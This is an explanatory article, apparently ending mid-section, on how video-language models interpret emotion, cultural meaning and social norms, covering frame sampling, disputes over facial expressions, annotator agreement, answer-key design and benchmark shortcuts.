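# How reliably vision-language models interpret emotion, cultural meaning and social values in video

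## What video interpretation involves and how models do it

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes pictures and text as input and produces text. When applied to video, it works as a video-language model, which receives still frames from the video, sometimes with the sound or a transcript of the speech, and answers a question about them. Most tests of such models have covered visible things, such as which objects appear and who does what. Researchers, platforms and companies now also ask what mood a video conveys, what it implies beyond what it shows, and which social norms or values it expresses. Competent viewers disagree on these questions, and the evidence for an answer may lie in a song, a half-second glance or knowledge that the file doesn't contain.

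### One clip, several readings

*ViMU* (Li and Wang, 2026), a test of whether models can work out the implied meaning of online videos, gives the example of a short clip from a stage show. A young woman in a school-uniform-style outfit kneels and moves her arms into an awkward pose, then smiles and puts her hands together while others on stage react. Someone has added the caption "What is she trying to do?", a picture of Doge (the dog from a long-running internet joke) wearing a hat in the lower-left corner, and a soundtrack of "Erika", a German army song. Li and Wang read the result as an allusion to Nazi imagery. The song and the dog turn a pose that would otherwise look only clumsy into a political joke that aims to shock.

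The kneeling, the caption, the dog and the song are all literal content, the things a camera or microphone records. Expressed emotion is what a person in the video shows or appears to feel. In this clip, the evidence for it is the smile, which could be amusement, embarrassment or stage manners. Evoked emotion is what the video makes a viewer feel. One person laughs and another is disgusted, but neither reaction is on the screen. Emotional tone is the overall mood created by the video's content, sound, delivery and editing. The tone of this clip is mocking, although the woman does not seem to mock anybody.

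Implied meaning is what a video communicates beyond a literal description, here the allusion to Nazism. Social norms are shared expectations about how people should behave in a given situation. The joke depends on breaking the norm that people do not play with Nazi symbols for fun. Social values are the broader goals that people or groups treat as important, such as tradition, achievement or care for others. It is hard to tell which values the clip expresses, since its editor may admire the imagery, ridicule it or just want attention.

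Li and Wang borrow the idea of a second layer from the French critic Roland Barthes, who described myth as a system of signs built on top of another one. A picture with a plain meaning becomes raw material for a cultural or ideological meaning. In *Towards High-Level Semantic Intelligence*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) write the step between the layers as an inference, {c₁, c₂, …, cₙ} ⊢ y, where the c's are clues and y is the conclusion a viewer draws from them jointly, using background knowledge. In the stage-show clip, the clues include the pose, the song and the dog in its hat. The conclusion hardly follows if the song is removed or the viewer doesn't know it, which is why Song and colleagues expect readings to vary with a person's knowledge, experience and cultural background.

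*ViMU* itself contains a small example of this. Another of its clips shows a cartoon Isaac Newton reading under a tree while a second character holds up an apple, then cuts to a person moving through a dark field with arms spread like wings. Li and Wang give two reasonable but different explanations of the joke. Their annotation describes the clip as an absurd take on flight, while their caption says that the apple missed Newton and so set physics back.

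Research on emotion does not always separate the emotions attributed to people in an image from those evoked in viewers. The survey *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one family of tasks that covers both. The usual label sets also have separate origins. Paul Ekman's six emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) describe families with characteristic expressions, whereas Mikels's eight, which add categories such as awe and amusement, came from observers' responses to images. A score for "emotion recognition" may therefore refer to the emotions of the people shown or of the viewers, and the test's name does not always make clear which. *NarraScore* (2026), a paper on generating soundtracks, points out that music has to fit the atmosphere and tension viewers perceive, and that facial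 cues are a poor guide to these.

The level that matters depends on the use. Social researchers label large collections of videos to study how people talk about a subject. Moderators need the implied meaning, because a hateful joke can consist of individually harmless frames. Advertisers care about an advertisement's tone and the feeling it evokes. Employers, schools or police forces may want to assess people by the emotion they express in their face and voice, and some places limit this by law. Li and Wang list moderation as a benefit of better models, and profiling and surveillance as dangers.

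### From video file to written answer

A minute of video at 30 frames a second contains 1,800 images. Processing them all takes a lot of computation, so the software first picks a sample. A visual encoder, a neural network usually trained beforehand on images paired with text, turns each chosen frame into vectors, or lists of numbers. An adapter converts these into the same kind of tokens, or units, that the language model uses for words. A separate audio encoder processes the sound, or a speech recogniser gives the model a transcript.

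According to Google's developer documentation for its Gemini models, as of September 2026, the software takes one frame per second by default. Each frame becomes 258 tokens, or 66 at the low-resolution setting, and each second of sound becomes 32. A one-minute clip therefore uses 60 × 258 + 60 × 32 = 17,400 tokens, or 5,880 at low resolution, plus some metadata. The low-resolution setting loses fine text and small details, which in an edited clip may include the caption needed to understand the joke.

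The language model then writes its answer one token at a time. In Wu and colleagues' notation, each new token is

rᵢ = argmax π(r | Q, X, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁),

meaning the token r to which the model π gives the highest probability, given the question Q, the video evidence X and the tokens already written. The procedure yields one answer. If the evidence supports an ironic reading only slightly better than a sincere one, the text may still assert irony flatly. A user can ask for percentages instead, but the percentages are more text from the same process, and someone has to check them against human judgments before treating them as probabilities.

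Models lose the most information from sound when they receive it as a transcript, which keeps the words but drops the voice and music. In the *ViMU* tests, models received evenly sampled frames and a transcript that could be noisy, partial or empty. The lyric in the stage-show clip is about a little flower blooming on the heath. The words don't mention the military, so a model has to recognise them as the opening of an army song. If the speech recogniser skips the singing, the model has only an awkward pose and a dog in a hat to interpret. Film loses even more, because a transcript leaves out music chosen to heighten the emotion, as it was in the 1,432 film clips used in *Learning to Hear by Seeing* (2025).

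Giving a model real audio helps less than one might expect. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) reviews several recent studies in which speech models relied on the words and gave little weight to the voice. In one study of four models, the answers about emotion matched the words far more closely than the prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech), even when the prompt told the models to ignore the words. In another, models detected conflicts between words and voice, as in sarcasm, but could not identify the emotion. These tests used audio without pictures, and seeing a face might help where the voice did not. Still, they show that a model can receive a signal that has little influence on its answer.

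### Five frames from a minute

The loss from frame sampling is the easiest to calculate, and a study of TikTok shows it in practice. For *Interpreting Multimodal Communication at Scale in Short-Form Video*, Zha and Chang (2026) collected 162,965 posts about social anxiety disorder, published in the United States between January 2020 and January 2025, to find out which features went with high view counts. They took five evenly spaced frames from every video, 814,825 images in all. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, rated each frame for features such as selfie framing or special effects. Separate software, Py-Feat, scored the facial expressions, and OpenAI's Whisper transcribed the speech.

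Suppose one of these videos lasts 60 seconds and the model receives five frames, each from the middle of a 12-second segment. The frames fall at 6, 18, 30, 42 and 54 seconds. (If the sample includes the very first and last moments, the gaps grow to 15 seconds.) With 12-second gaps, an event that lasts one second and could happen at any time has about one chance in twelve of appearing in a frame, and a three-second shot has about one in four. In general, the probability that N frames from a video of T seconds include an event of d seconds is roughly N × d / T, as long as d is shorter than the gap. Five frames from a three-minute video are 36 seconds apart, so the one-second event has about one chance in 36 of appearing. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Video Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a built-in limitation of fixed frame counts, because the model misses more of the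 video as its length increases.

Sampling frames can hide how a video changes scenes, as well as the events between frames. If frames at 18 and 30 seconds come from different scenes, they don't show whether the video faded slowly from one to the other or cut abruptly, and in the Newton clip the abrupt cut is the joke.

Zha and Chang argue that five frames are enough because the format, people and setting of a short video tend to stay the same throughout. That seems right for deciding whether a video is a selfie, but it is a weaker defence for facial expressions, which change from second to second. One of the study's main findings depends on those expressions, since it found that happy and neutral faces predicted views more clearly than the sentiment of captions or speech did. In an accuracy check on a random sample of 200 items, the GPT-4o-mini labels matched human judgments for 90% of captions,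 86.5% of transcripts and 83.5% of images. This check does not resolve the concern about expressions, because its image labels covered format, such as split screens and wide shots, rather than mood, and were compared with single frames rather than the videos they came from.

Moments missed at random partly average out over 160,000 videos, so a general pattern can still emerge from sampling too unreliable for judging a single video. Systematic misses do not average out, so if punchlines tend to come in the last two seconds, a frame taken at 54 seconds will regularly miss them. Zha and Chang acknowledge as limitations that they treated videos as static snapshots and that their audio measures could not separate speech from the music often laid over it on TikTok.

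More frames help up to a point. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Moment-Video*, wrote 1,000 questions whose answers depend on brief visible events. In a subset of 300 questions for which they timed the events, 87.7% of the decisive moments lasted a second or less. Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro answered 26.9% of all the questions correctly at one frame per second and 38.3% at five, but only about 36% at eight and sixteen. People answered 84.3% of a sample of the questions correctly. Models often failed even when they had the frames they needed. Human reviewers checked the frames that several open-weight models (models whose parameters are public) had received at eight frames per second, and judged them sufficient to answer 278 to 291 of the 300 questions, depending on the model. The models got only 21.2% to 31.6% of those questions right. The questions are about physical events, such as how many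 times something moved, so the figures do not apply directly to mood or irony. A gloomy atmosphere that fills a whole scene, for example, should be much easier to capture with few frames than a wink.

Developers have begun to replace evenly spaced frame sampling. *Shot-Aware Frame Sampling for Video Understanding* (2026) criticises it for selecting near-duplicates from long static shots while missing short events, and proposes choosing frames by shot, with content moderation as an intended use. Google warns in its documentation that sampling one frame per second may miss details in videos with rapid motion or quick scene changes. It also describes an "agentic" mode, available only in some recent models such as Gemini 3.8 Flash, in which the model selects which stretches of the video, sound or transcript to load, and at what frame rate. Google reports up to 88% fewer tokens and about 7% higher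 quality on long videos. Whether the mode helps with implied meaning is less clear, since a model that has not detected an allusion may not load the frame that carries it.

### Language and country as stand-ins for culture

The clues in a video mean different things to different audiences, so researchers want to know how well models do across cultures. Culture is hard to measure, so most studies use a simpler proxy. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 375 papers on culture in language technology, a field that still works mainly with text. Of these, 72.8% used language as their main proxy for culture, 22.2% used country or region, and 5% used something else. Coverage was also uneven. Among the papers that used language and compared at most ten groups, over half included English and about a third included Chinese.

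Language is a convenient proxy for culture because every text has one, whereas a person's beliefs, community or local institutions enter the data only if somebody writes them down. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) makes this point and then illustrates the drawback with a question in Spanish, which might come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. One culture can also have several languages, as *Culture is Everywhere* (2025) notes.

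Nationality is also an imprecise marker of culture, because nations are political units and not culturally uniform. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) examined 57 papers in *Culture is Not Trivia* and found that 36% used nationality to mark cultural boundaries. A single score for India or the United States averages over regions, religions, classes and generations, so it could hide that a model does well for a dominant group and badly for everyone else. Zhou and colleagues add that a language label usually refers to the standard variety, which leaves out dialect speakers.

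Researchers also can't treat the language of a prompt and the user's stated country as interchangeable. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) tested three text models on value-laden questions, varying both the prompt language and the user's stated country. Naming a country shifted the answers strongly in all three models, but the effect of language depended on the model. Anthropic's Claude, for example, moved further towards collectivist values when the prompt was in the user's native language than when it was in English and named the same country.

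Video makes the labels even harder to apply, because the maker, the people shown and the intended viewers may belong to different cultures. The edited stage-show clip has an English caption, a German song and a dog from an internet joke. The group that matters most for interpreting it is the people who know both the song and the conventions of that kind of meme. They live in many countries, so labelling the clip English or German would miss them.

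## Whose reading counts as correct

Testing a model requires a reference answer, a label or explanation to score the model's answer against. A careful person can supply one for how many people are in a room by counting them, but somebody has to decide what would make an answer right before anyone can supply one for how one of those people feels. Psychologists were arguing about that long before vision-language models existed.

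### What a face can tell a viewer

In 2005, emotion-recognition software rated the Mona Lisa 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry, according to Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026). Nobody can check those numbers against what the sitter felt, so they can be right only in the weaker sense of predicting which words viewers would choose for the painting.

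Paul Ekman is the best-known defender of the stronger claim, that a face reveals the emotion itself. In his account, the characteristic expressions of six emotions evolved as signals that people everywhere make and recognise. (Darwin claimed universality only for the particular expressions he had studied, according to a reply to critics on Ekman's website.) The hardest test was among people who had seen few Western images of emotion. In a 1972 study, Fore people in Papua New Guinea heard short stories and showed how their faces would look if they were the person in the story. Then 34 American students watched videotapes of nine of them and picked one of six emotion words for each pose, so guessing would be right about 17% of the time. The students chose the intended word for 73% of the happy poses, 68% of the sad, 51% of the angry and 46% of the disgusted, but only 27% of the surprised and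 18% of the fearful.

In their review *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) treat posed faces as evidence of what people believe about expressions, which may differ from what their faces do. They also cite a later experiment in which Trobriand Islanders, who live elsewhere in Papua New Guinea, labelled Ekman's photographs of the Fore in daily life. The islanders chose Ekman's labels no more often than chance would predict. Other work found that they read the wide-eyed, gasping face as a threat, whereas Ekman counts it as fear. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports two studies in northern Tanzania that also found little evidence of universal recognition. Scoring "fear" as the right answer for a gasping face in a worldwide test therefore means adopting Ekman's side of the dispute.

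Most research compares less isolated groups, and its results partly support both camps. *On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition* (Elfenbein and Ambady, 2002) pooled these studies and found that people recognised emotions across cultures at better than chance levels, but did better when the face belonged to their own national, ethnic or regional group. *Basic emotion method used on non-Western samples*, an online note to Barrett's book on emotion, reports that across 87 articles and more than 22,000 participants, agreement averaged just under 80% for faces from the participant's own culture and 68% for others. The gap was smaller between groups with more exposure to each other. Majority groups also judged minority faces less well than minority groups judged majority faces, which matters for any labelling project that recruits mainly from a majority.

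Matsumoto (2002), in *Methodological Requirements to Test a Possible In-Group Advantage in Judging Emotions*, replied that most of the pooled studies could not show an in-group advantage. In 66 of the 97 studies, several groups judged a single set of faces. If American judges outscore Japanese judges on American faces, they may just be better at the task, and both groups would also have to judge Japanese faces to rule that out. Only 21 studies had each group judge both its own and the other group's faces. In Matsumoto's own balanced experiment, 41 American and 44 Japanese judges labelled photographs of white and Japanese posers who had moved exactly the same muscles by the same amount. The Americans scored higher on both sets for every emotion except happiness, where the two groups tied.

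However, if people in two cultures scowl slightly differently, as the "dialect" theory of emotion supposes, using photographs with identical muscle movements removes a difference that would help insiders and that ordinary video keeps. A later meta-analysis of voices, *Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression* (2021), again found an in-group advantage, which was larger when the speaker's and listener's cultures were further apart. Some advantage for insiders therefore seems likely in video too, though the twelve-point gap is only a rough guide to its size.

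All these percentages measure agreement, either between viewers or between a viewer and the person who posed the face or chose the picture. Barrett and colleagues object that researchers often call this agreement accuracy, although it does not establish what anyone felt. Before accepting a scowl as a sign of anger, they want evidence that angry people usually scowl (reliability), that people rarely scowl otherwise (specificity), that both patterns hold across studies and populations (generalisability), and that the people in question really were angry (validity). For reliability, they cite a meta-analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants. The expected facial configuration correlated with measures of the emotion at 0.32 on average and appeared in 19% of emotional episodes. Only eight of 55 winning judo fighters gave the eye-wrinkling "Duchenne" smile that many people take as the sign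 of real happiness, and all eight did so while interacting with someone.

Evidence on specificity is scarcer, because most published studies do not report how often a facial expression appears without the emotion. A 2026 paper by Barrett and others reports that people in Western studies scowl on 35% of the occasions when they are angry, according to a summary on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (2026). In a hypothetical office video, a woman is angry in 100 of 1,000 moments and scowls in 5% of the other 900 because she is concentrating or the light is bad. If she also scowls in 35% of the angry moments, she scowls 35 times with anger and 45 times without it. A model that labels every scowl "angry" is wrong in 45 of those 80 cases and misses 65 of the 100 angry moments. Before trusting the label, a developer would have to measure the actual rates of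 anger and of scowling without anger.

Viewers' readings also shift with context. *Professional actors demonstrate variability* used photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios, and found that the actors' faces matched only three of 13 emotion categories (fear, happiness and surprise) with even moderate reliability and specificity. Participants rated the same face differently when they also saw the scenario. An annotator who sees only a cropped face may therefore disagree with one who watches the whole scene, even if both are careful.

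The largest study of faces in video gives the universal view its best support. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, Cowen, Keltner and colleagues analysed six million videos from 144 countries. A neural network trained on human raters' labels of short clips identified the expressions, and other networks identified the context, such as a wedding or a fireworks display. The researchers then measured how strongly each expression was associated with each context in 12 world regions. About 70% of the pattern was the same across all regions. For instance, faces that the network labelled "triumph" appeared at sporting events, and those it labelled "amusement" appeared with practical jokes.

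Circularity is a concern because a smiling face might lead the software to call a scene a party. Cowen and Prasad (2021), in *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe*, explain that for half the videos the context came only from titles and descriptions, and the result held. The human labels are a weaker point. According to Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*, the raters were English speakers in India, who made 273,599 ratings of 186,744 clips, or about one and a half per clip. They had no training or definitions, because Cowen and colleagues wanted to know how an average person would see each expression.

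Barrett replied that all the raters came from one culture and had to choose emotion words such as "anger" instead of descriptions such as "scowl". Jeffrey Cohn, a psychologist who had reviewed the paper for the journal, stressed that no expression corresponds to a single emotion. Cowen agreed that the study did not infer anyone's feelings, and added that the same expression at a sporting event might go with a happier experience in one culture than in another.

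Using one group of raters means that faces from every region are judged by the same standard, but it also means that the study could not show whether viewers in Brazil would name the same faces differently. The study's network predicts what an English-speaking rater in India would call a face, which is a good label as long as users know that is what it represents. Cowen's later work partly addresses the missing link between expression and feeling. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, which analysed 45,231 videos of people reacting in North America, Europe and Japan, identifies 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences.

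For expressed emotion, the defensible reference answer is a statement like "viewers from this group, who have seen this much of the scene, say that she looks angry". Both Barrett and Cowen could accept such a label, and researchers can check it by asking more viewers. Evoked emotion is simpler in one respect, because viewers are the authorities on their own reactions, so two viewers who report different reactions can both be right.

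More computing power does not remove the need to choose. Barrett's 2026 paper examined machine-learning studies from both camps and, InternetUA reports, concluded that the models had reproduced the assumptions and examples their makers supplied. In *Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience*, Westlin, Singh and colleagues (2025) reanalysed data from a neuroscience study that had matched patterns of brain activity to 34 emotion categories, using ratings averaged over a group. When they made fewer assumptions about how people vary, the matches disappeared and they found large differences between individuals instead. People who build tests for video models face the same choice whenever they combine several annotators' answers into one.

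### Agreement beyond chance

Two annotators who label clips by tossing coins will agree on half of them, so raw agreement can look better than it is. An agreement coefficient corrects for this. Its usual form is

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the share of items on which annotators agree and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A value of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The various coefficients differ mainly in how they estimate chance.

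Suppose two annotators watch 100 clips, decide whether the behaviour in each follows or breaks a social norm, and agree on 90. Free-marginal kappa treats the two labels as equally likely, so Pₑ is 0.5 and

κ = (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

Other versions, such as Fleiss's kappa, estimate chance from how often the annotators used each label. If 90% of the labels are "follows", two people choosing at random in those proportions would agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Now

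κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

Both calculations use the same clips and answers. The lower figure, 0.44, is the better warning for a test of whether models notice broken norms, because the clips that matter most in such a test are the violations. If each annotator reported ten violations, the totals work out only if they agreed on five of them, so when one annotator saw a violation, the other had an even chance of seeing it too. A defender of free-marginal kappa can still fairly say that 0.44 makes two people who agree nine times out of ten look careless merely because violations are rare.

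Krippendorff's alpha, another common coefficient, is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be used when the number of annotators varies between items. An alpha of 0.31 means that annotators disagreed roughly 69% as often as they would have by chance.

### Four ways to write the answer key

*ArtECulture* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses majority votes by native speakers to decide which reading is correct. The task is to name the emotion that each of 6,792 still artworks evokes in English, Chinese and Arabic speakers, and it includes no video. For a picture of a solitary figure looking at the moon, Chinese viewers tended to see loneliness and chose sadness, while English and Arabic speakers chose contentment. For newly collected images, three people in each language picked one of nine categories. If they had no majority, two more people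 voted. Chen and colleagues dropped images that still had no majority, keeping 1,864 of 2,783. The test's other images came from an older collection, ArtELingo, in which only 43% of images had a majority emotion among English speakers and 40% among Arabic speakers. Chen and colleagues took only the images with a majority in all three languages.

This selection removes many of the images that people disagree about most. Even so, alpha was only 0.309 among English speakers, 0.324 among Chinese speakers and 0.306 among Arabic speakers. Fleiss's kappa across the three language groups, calculated from each group's majority emotion, was 0.088. All three groups had the same majority emotion for 13.6% of the images, and three different ones for 20.3%. These figures imply that, on average, two groups matched on about 36% of images, compared with about 29% expected by chance.

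Some of that gap may not be cultural. Each label comes from a handful of votes, and a second panel of English speakers would sometimes have chosen a different label, but no two panels from the same language were compared. Emotion words also don't translate exactly, and Barrett and colleagues note that the standard categories come from modern American English. Still, pooling votes usually makes labels more stable, so two English panels should agree more closely than two English individuals do. A kappa of 0.088 between groups is low enough that a real difference in reactions seems to be the main cause.

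Voting works when annotators choose from a list, but it is much harder when they have to find a norm and put it into words, as Varimalla, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in a pilot for *VideoNorms*. Annotators who started from scratch could name many different norms in one scene, and the work was slow, expensive and tiring. The researchers therefore had Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro draft annotations for 1,011 items, using 15-second clips from four American and four Chinese television shows. Each draft included a norm, whether the characters followed or broke it, and evidence from the words and the pictures. Three annotators who had grown up in the relevant culture then corrected each draft, or explicitly confirmed it if they changed nothing.

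The three annotators changed between 18% and 26% of the fields in the drafts for each American show, and between 42% and 53% for each Chinese show. After this editing, all three agreed on 54.0% of the American items and 14.2% of the Chinese ones. All three disagreed on 8.2% of the American items and 40.8% of the Chinese ones.

Differences in how often annotators edited Gemini's drafts may explain the lower agreement among Chinese viewers, who don't necessarily agree less about their own norms. Annotators who accept the same draft automatically agree with each other, whereas three people who each rewrite a bad draft can easily end up with three different texts. Psychologists call the pull of a first suggestion anchoring, and it may have raised agreement most where Gemini wrote the most plausible drafts. A low edit rate could mean that the drafts were right or merely good enough to pass. To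 separate the two, researchers would need some annotators who never see a draft. Editing also can't recover a norm that Gemini overlooked, and Varimalla and colleagues say they aimed for correct norms rather than complete coverage.

The coefficients that they report need care too. They say violations are too rare for traditional coefficients, so in the text they report free-marginal kappas of 0.89 for the American legal drama *Suits* and 0.95 for the Chinese drama *Best Partner*. A table in the same paper lists Fleiss's kappas of 0.76 and 0.66. The paper does not explain the difference, but both pairs could be correct if about 87% of the labels for *Suits* and 96% of those for *Best Partner* were "adherence". The choice of coefficient also affects the ranking, because *Best Partner* has the highest agreement of the Chinese shows in the text, while the comedy *Amazing Night* ranks first in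 the table. Both coefficients cover only items on which the annotators already agreed about which norm was at stake, so they leave out the harder part of the task.

For the final test of 542 items, Varimalla and colleagues kept items on which all three annotators agreed. They sent two-to-one splits to two more annotators and kept those where four of the five agreed. About 71 of the 500 Chinese items had been unanimous, so at least 198 of the 269 Chinese items in the final test must have begun as splits. A model marked wrong on one of these may have given the same answer as the outvoted annotator.

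Li and Wang also had both advanced closed-source models and human experts annotate and filter the material for *ViMU* over several rounds, which left 588 videos. Even experts could disagree about some of the categories. For example, one clip makes a joke of background sounds that resemble a racial slur, and a viewer could reasonably assign it to the social value family "Social Evaluation / Devaluation", to "Identity / Ideological Signaling", or to both. An expert who sees a model's label first may accept it before forming a view. Labels that models helped to write may also favour related models in the test, because related models tend to make similar choices and use similar phrasing.

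Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Frames of Multimodal Drivelology*, avoided this problem by keeping models out of the labelling. Their dataset, DrivelHub+, contains 1,000 social-media videos that look like nonsense but make a point. In one, someone divides and tears sheets of paper in ways that stand for historical punishments. Five annotators each watched every clip and wrote an explanation of it, which took about 1,000 hours in total at about five clips an hour. They then compared their five explanations of each clip and decided whether to keep one, merge them, revise the explanation or drop the clip.

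Under this method, five people interpret each clip independently before discussing it. A confident member can still sway the discussion, and the single explanation it produces does not record how much the five readings differed. Wang and colleagues report a different check, in which two outsiders reviewed whether each retained clip belonged in the collection and reached 89% agreement. That result concerns inclusion and provides little evidence about whether the explanations are right. The agreement may also be barely above chance. If the figure is agreement between the two reviewers, and each accepted 94% of the clips, they would agree on 88.7% of clips by chance alone (0.94² + 0.06²).

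### One label, one per culture or the whole spread

A single majority label is the easiest answer key to score against, and sometimes it is enough. Once someone explains a pun, most viewers can see that the explanation fits. On DrivelHub+, a human baseline matched the reference explanation for 99.7% of clips, partly because clips whose meaning the annotators could not agree on had already been removed.

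Emotional reactions are different. In *ArtECulture*, the most common emotion for each picture received on average 70.8% of the English votes, 76.3% of the Chinese and 70.1% of the Arabic. The models are tested by giving one answer per picture and earning a point if it matches the most common one. If the English annotators took the same test, they would average about 71%, because the share who earn the point on each picture is the share who chose the most common emotion. Only a viewer who always chose that emotion would score 100%. The best model that Chen and colleagues tested without further training scored just under 50% overall, which is about 22 points below the average annotator, a smaller gap than the 50 points between the model and a perfect score.

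Even 71% probably overstates how often a new viewer would match the majority label, because the annotators' own votes helped decide the labels and a majority of five votes is always at least 60%. If a picture makes 60% of a population feel awe and 40% feel sadness, three people chosen at random will be unanimous 28% of the time and split two to one otherwise, so the average majority share will be 76%. But the majority will choose sadness 35% of the time, and a new viewer from the same population will match the majority label on only about 53% of such pictures. Small panels can therefore produce shares like those in *ArtECulture* even when the population is close to evenly divided.

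A model can legitimately score higher than the typical viewer on this test, because predicting what most people will say is a different task from reacting to a picture. A person with unusual tastes who knows the public well could do the same.

Giving each culture its own label avoids the serious error of treating one answer as correct for every group. A model that ignored culture and always gave the answer that satisfied the most groups could score at most about 64% on *ArtECulture*, based on the overlap between the dataset's three sets of labels. Separate labels matter even more for norms, because a norm is an expectation within a group, and we can't judge whether a guest was polite without knowing where the dinner takes place. But a single label for "Arabic speakers" still hides the disagreement reflected in an alpha of 0.306, and about three-quarters of the Arabic speakers Chen and colleagues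 recruited as annotators lived in Egypt.

The remaining option is to keep all the votes and ask the model for a distribution. Say that five viewers give a picture three votes for contentment, one for awe and one for sadness. Model A puts all its probability on contentment. Model B gives 50% to contentment, 30% to awe and 20% to sadness. Against a majority label, both get full marks. One simple way to score the whole spread is to add up the differences between the model's percentages and the viewers' and halve the total:

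D = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|,

where pᵢ is the model's share for emotion i and qᵢ is the viewers'. Model A is off by 0.4 and model B by 0.1. The measure rewards B for recognising that some people will not feel content, which is useful to an advertiser or a film editor.

Training a model to reproduce people's disagreements makes sense only if those disagreements reflect lasting differences between people. If they came from carelessness, the model would learn noise. The best evidence on this concerns text. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) had 1,079 people in the United States rate which values they saw in 5,211 English-language posts from X. Everyone who rated the post "Not every disability is visible!" agreed that it expressed concern for others and did not express tradition, but they split over humility. Agreement across the posts was low. The researchers then built a model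 that predicted each person's ratings after seeing a few of that person's own. People's ratings correlated more strongly with these predictions than with the consensus vote (a 28% relative improvement) or with other people's ratings (66%). Random slips would not be predictable in this way, so part of the disagreement must come from stable differences in how people read a post. The size of the effect may not carry over to video, or to other countries and languages.

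Estimating the distribution of answers takes many more viewers. With five votes, an estimate that 60% of people feel contentment has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, so it is nearly useless for ranking models. With 50 votes, the error falls to about 7 points. The five annotators of DrivelHub+ spent 1,000 hours producing five readings of each of 1,000 clips. At the same speed, 1,000 hours of annotation would have produced 50 readings of each of 100 clips. The larger collection is more useful for puns and allusions, where one explanation usually convinces people once they hear it. For mood and values, 100 clips with a well-measured spread of answers would reveal more about a model than 1,000 clips whose majority label might change if three more viewers voted.

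## Testing whether an answer comes from the video

A model can give the right answer without using the video. The wording of the question may suggest the answer, or the model may pick the most common label and be right most of the time. Researchers look for these shortcuts by changing how they ask and score questions, and by removing parts of the input to see how far the score falls.

### What the question gives away

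A multiple-choice question about implied meaning includes the right interpretation among its options, so a model only has to recognise it, which is easier than producing it. A model that would never produce the Nazi imagery interpretation from the stage-show clip alone might still choose it from a list, because the other options don't explain the song and the dog in its hat as well.

Models can often answer questions about a video without seeing it. *Watch Before You Answer* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave models only the questions and answer options from three tests of general video understanding. On one of them, VideoMME, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 58.2% right and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got 51.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. Some questions give away the answer, since a cookie that someone has decorated presumably "becomes more colorful". Others can be answered from general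 knowledge, such as that a person climbing down a cliff uses a rope, or by elimination, as when a wok is the only sensible place to pour cooking oil. A model can also base its answer on a typical scene, such as a cat grooming itself, and happen to be right.

VideoMME had tried to prevent this by removing questions that a leading model of the time could answer without the video. This protection weakens as models get better at guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 53.3% without the video, about five points less than its successor. A chance-level blind score is therefore weaker evidence when it comes from a weaker model. *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), a test built on first-person recordings, passed with a blind score of 23.8% on four-option questions, where chance is 25%. But it used a fairly small model, Qwen3-8B, and a stronger one might find clues that it missed.

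Questions about norms are especially easy to answer without the video. In *DementiaCare-Bench* (2026), a test about caring for people with dementia, Qwen3-VL-32B answered every clinical safety question correctly without seeing any video frames, because those questions ask what a caregiver should do in principle. Similarly, a model can answer that interrupting a grieving person is rude without seeing whether anyone in the clip did it.

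Open questions don't list the answer, but their wording can still hint at it. For *ViMU*, Li and Wang banned words such as "irony", "stereotype" and "offensive" from the open questions, and told the model that wrote the questions not to presuppose a hidden meaning. The other three *ViMU* tasks are multiple choice with several correct options, which raises the question of how to score a partly correct answer.

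One of those tasks asks which of five sources of evidence support the interpretation: the frames, the visible text, the editing, the transcript or the tone of the audio. Suppose the key for a clip lists the frames, the text and the editing. Exact-match scoring gives a point only for that precise set. *ViMU* gives partial credit, but any wrong selection reduces the score to zero:

score = |P ∩ G| / |G| if every option in P is also in G, and 0 otherwise,

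where P is the set of options the model selected and G is the set in the key. Another common measure, F1, is more forgiving of extra selections:

F1 = 2 × |P ∩ G| / (|P| + |G|).

| Model's selection | Exact match | *ViMU* rule | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Frames, text | 0 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Frames, text, editing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Frames, text, editing, audio tone | 0 | 0 | 0.86 |

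The *ViMU* rule gives zero to a model that finds all the evidence but adds one doubtful item, and a third of a point to a model that names only the frames. This is reasonable for a moderator who wants no false accusations, but a researcher who wants to find every clue would prefer F1.

### Grading free-text answers

When there are thousands of answers to open questions, they are usually graded by a model judge, a language model that compares each answer with the reference. The judge for DrivelHub+, a collection of apparently nonsensical videos, receives the clip with its sound, the human explanation and the tested model's explanation. It labels the two explanations "aligned" if they substantially match, and also scores the model's explanation with a rubric. The rubric gives up to 5 points for the main meaning, 3 for explaining how the video conveys it, 2 for its emotional or social implication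 and 2 for using the right evidence. It deducts up to 3 points for invented claims, 3 for describing only the surface and 2 for vagueness.

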